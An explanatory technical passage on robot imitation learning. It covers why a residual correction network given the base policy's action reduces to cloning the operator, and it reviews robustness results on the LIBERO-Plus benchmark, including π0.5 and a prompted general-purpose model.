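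The small correction network can cancel the large policy's action if it receives that action as an input. Let x be the images and the robot's state, a_b the large policy's action, a_h the operator's action, and Δ(a_b, x) the correction, which has to match a_h − a_b. The paper proves that learning Δ is equivalent to cloning the operator for any training set and any loss on the prediction error.

The proof takes one line of algebra. Define f(a_b, x) = a_b + Δ(a_b, x), the action that the robot carries out. The error on any example is

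$$\Delta(a_b, x) - (a_h - a_b) = f(a_b, x) - a_h$$

The left side is the error of the correction Δ, and the right side is the error of a policy f that clones the operator. Each f corresponds to exactly one Δ, equal to f − a_b, which the network can compute because a_b is among its inputs. The two problems therefore have the same solutions with the same losses.

For example, suppose the operator moves the gripper 5 cm to the right in one scene. If the large policy proposes 3 cm, the correction should be 2 cm, and if it proposes 8 cm, the correction should be −3 cm. A network that outputs 5 − a_b, where a_b is the large policy's proposed action, is right both times, but it cancels that action completely and has to learn the 5 cm by itself.

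More demonstrations don't change this, because the equation holds for each example separately. They would still improve the result, since cloning the operator works with unlimited data that cover every situation, but they can't make the network build on the large policy. That matters because Guo and colleagues want to correct a robot with an hour or two of an operator's help, which is far too little to learn a task from images.

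In simulation, the robot had to stick a soft pad onto a target. The large policy, π0.5, succeeded in 57.5% of trials by itself, in 95% with a correction network that didn't receive π0.5's action, and in 40% with a correction network that did.

In theory, leaving a_b out of the correction network's inputs may not fully solve the problem. The large policy computes a_b from images, the robot's state and an instruction. If the instruction is fixed and the policy is deterministic, a powerful enough correction network could work out a_b from the images and the state, and cancel it as before. In practice, the network is much too small to do this, and an extra penalty keeps its corrections close to zero wherever the operator hasn't intervened.

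### Recent results on LIBERO-Plus

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025), the benchmark of altered LIBERO tasks, suggests how quickly robot policies have become more robust. It changes the camera, the robot's starting position, instruction, lighting, background, image noise and object layout. In the original tests, the open model OpenVLA succeeded in 15.6% of the altered tasks. One version of OpenVLA-OFT, stronger than the one compared with DILL, succeeded in 69.6%.

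*ΔWAM* (2026) reported success rates on altered tasks of 87.8% for its own model, which predicts how the scene will change as well as how to act, and 85.7% for π0.5. The new model succeeded in 98.2% of the unaltered tasks, so the alterations still lowered its success rate by about ten points, and changes of viewpoint remained a weakness. In *RoboSeed* (2026), the success rate of a policy with no extra training for the altered tasks fell further, from 96.75% on LIBERO to 80.03% over 10,030 variants.

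A policy can score well on LIBERO-Plus and still rely on misleading cues. π0.5 is among the strongest models on this benchmark, but after Gerigk and colleagues fine-tuned it on two tasks, each shown from a different camera view, it followed the view in every trial where the views were swapped. LIBERO-Plus mostly tests unfamiliar conditions, whereas in the fine-tuning demonstrations the camera view predicted the task.

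Guo and colleagues report the highest success rate, 99.6%, for GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that they prompted but didn't fine-tune. The task, putting a mug into a microwave, was one of three they selected from LIBERO-Plus on which π0.5 did especially badly when the camera or the robot's starting position changed. Astra looks at the images and names a position for the gripper, and a separate program moves the arm there. Whenever an operator took over, the program wrote the robot's positions before and after the takeover into the next prompt. Without this help, Astra succeeded in 94.8% of trials.

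The result shows that the altered images contain enough information to do the task, and that a model with broad training can use it where a fine-tuned policy often fails. It is much weaker evidence about whether varied data fixes cloned policies. Guo and colleagues didn't train Astra to reproduce a set of LIBERO demonstrations, so it could not have learned which camera angle or background went with which action in them. Astra also chooses target positions only occasionally and is too slow for the continuous, fine corrections that cloned policies make. On a harder task, attaching a camera to a tripod, Astra never succeeded without help, and its success rate was 50% with the operator's corrections in its prompt.
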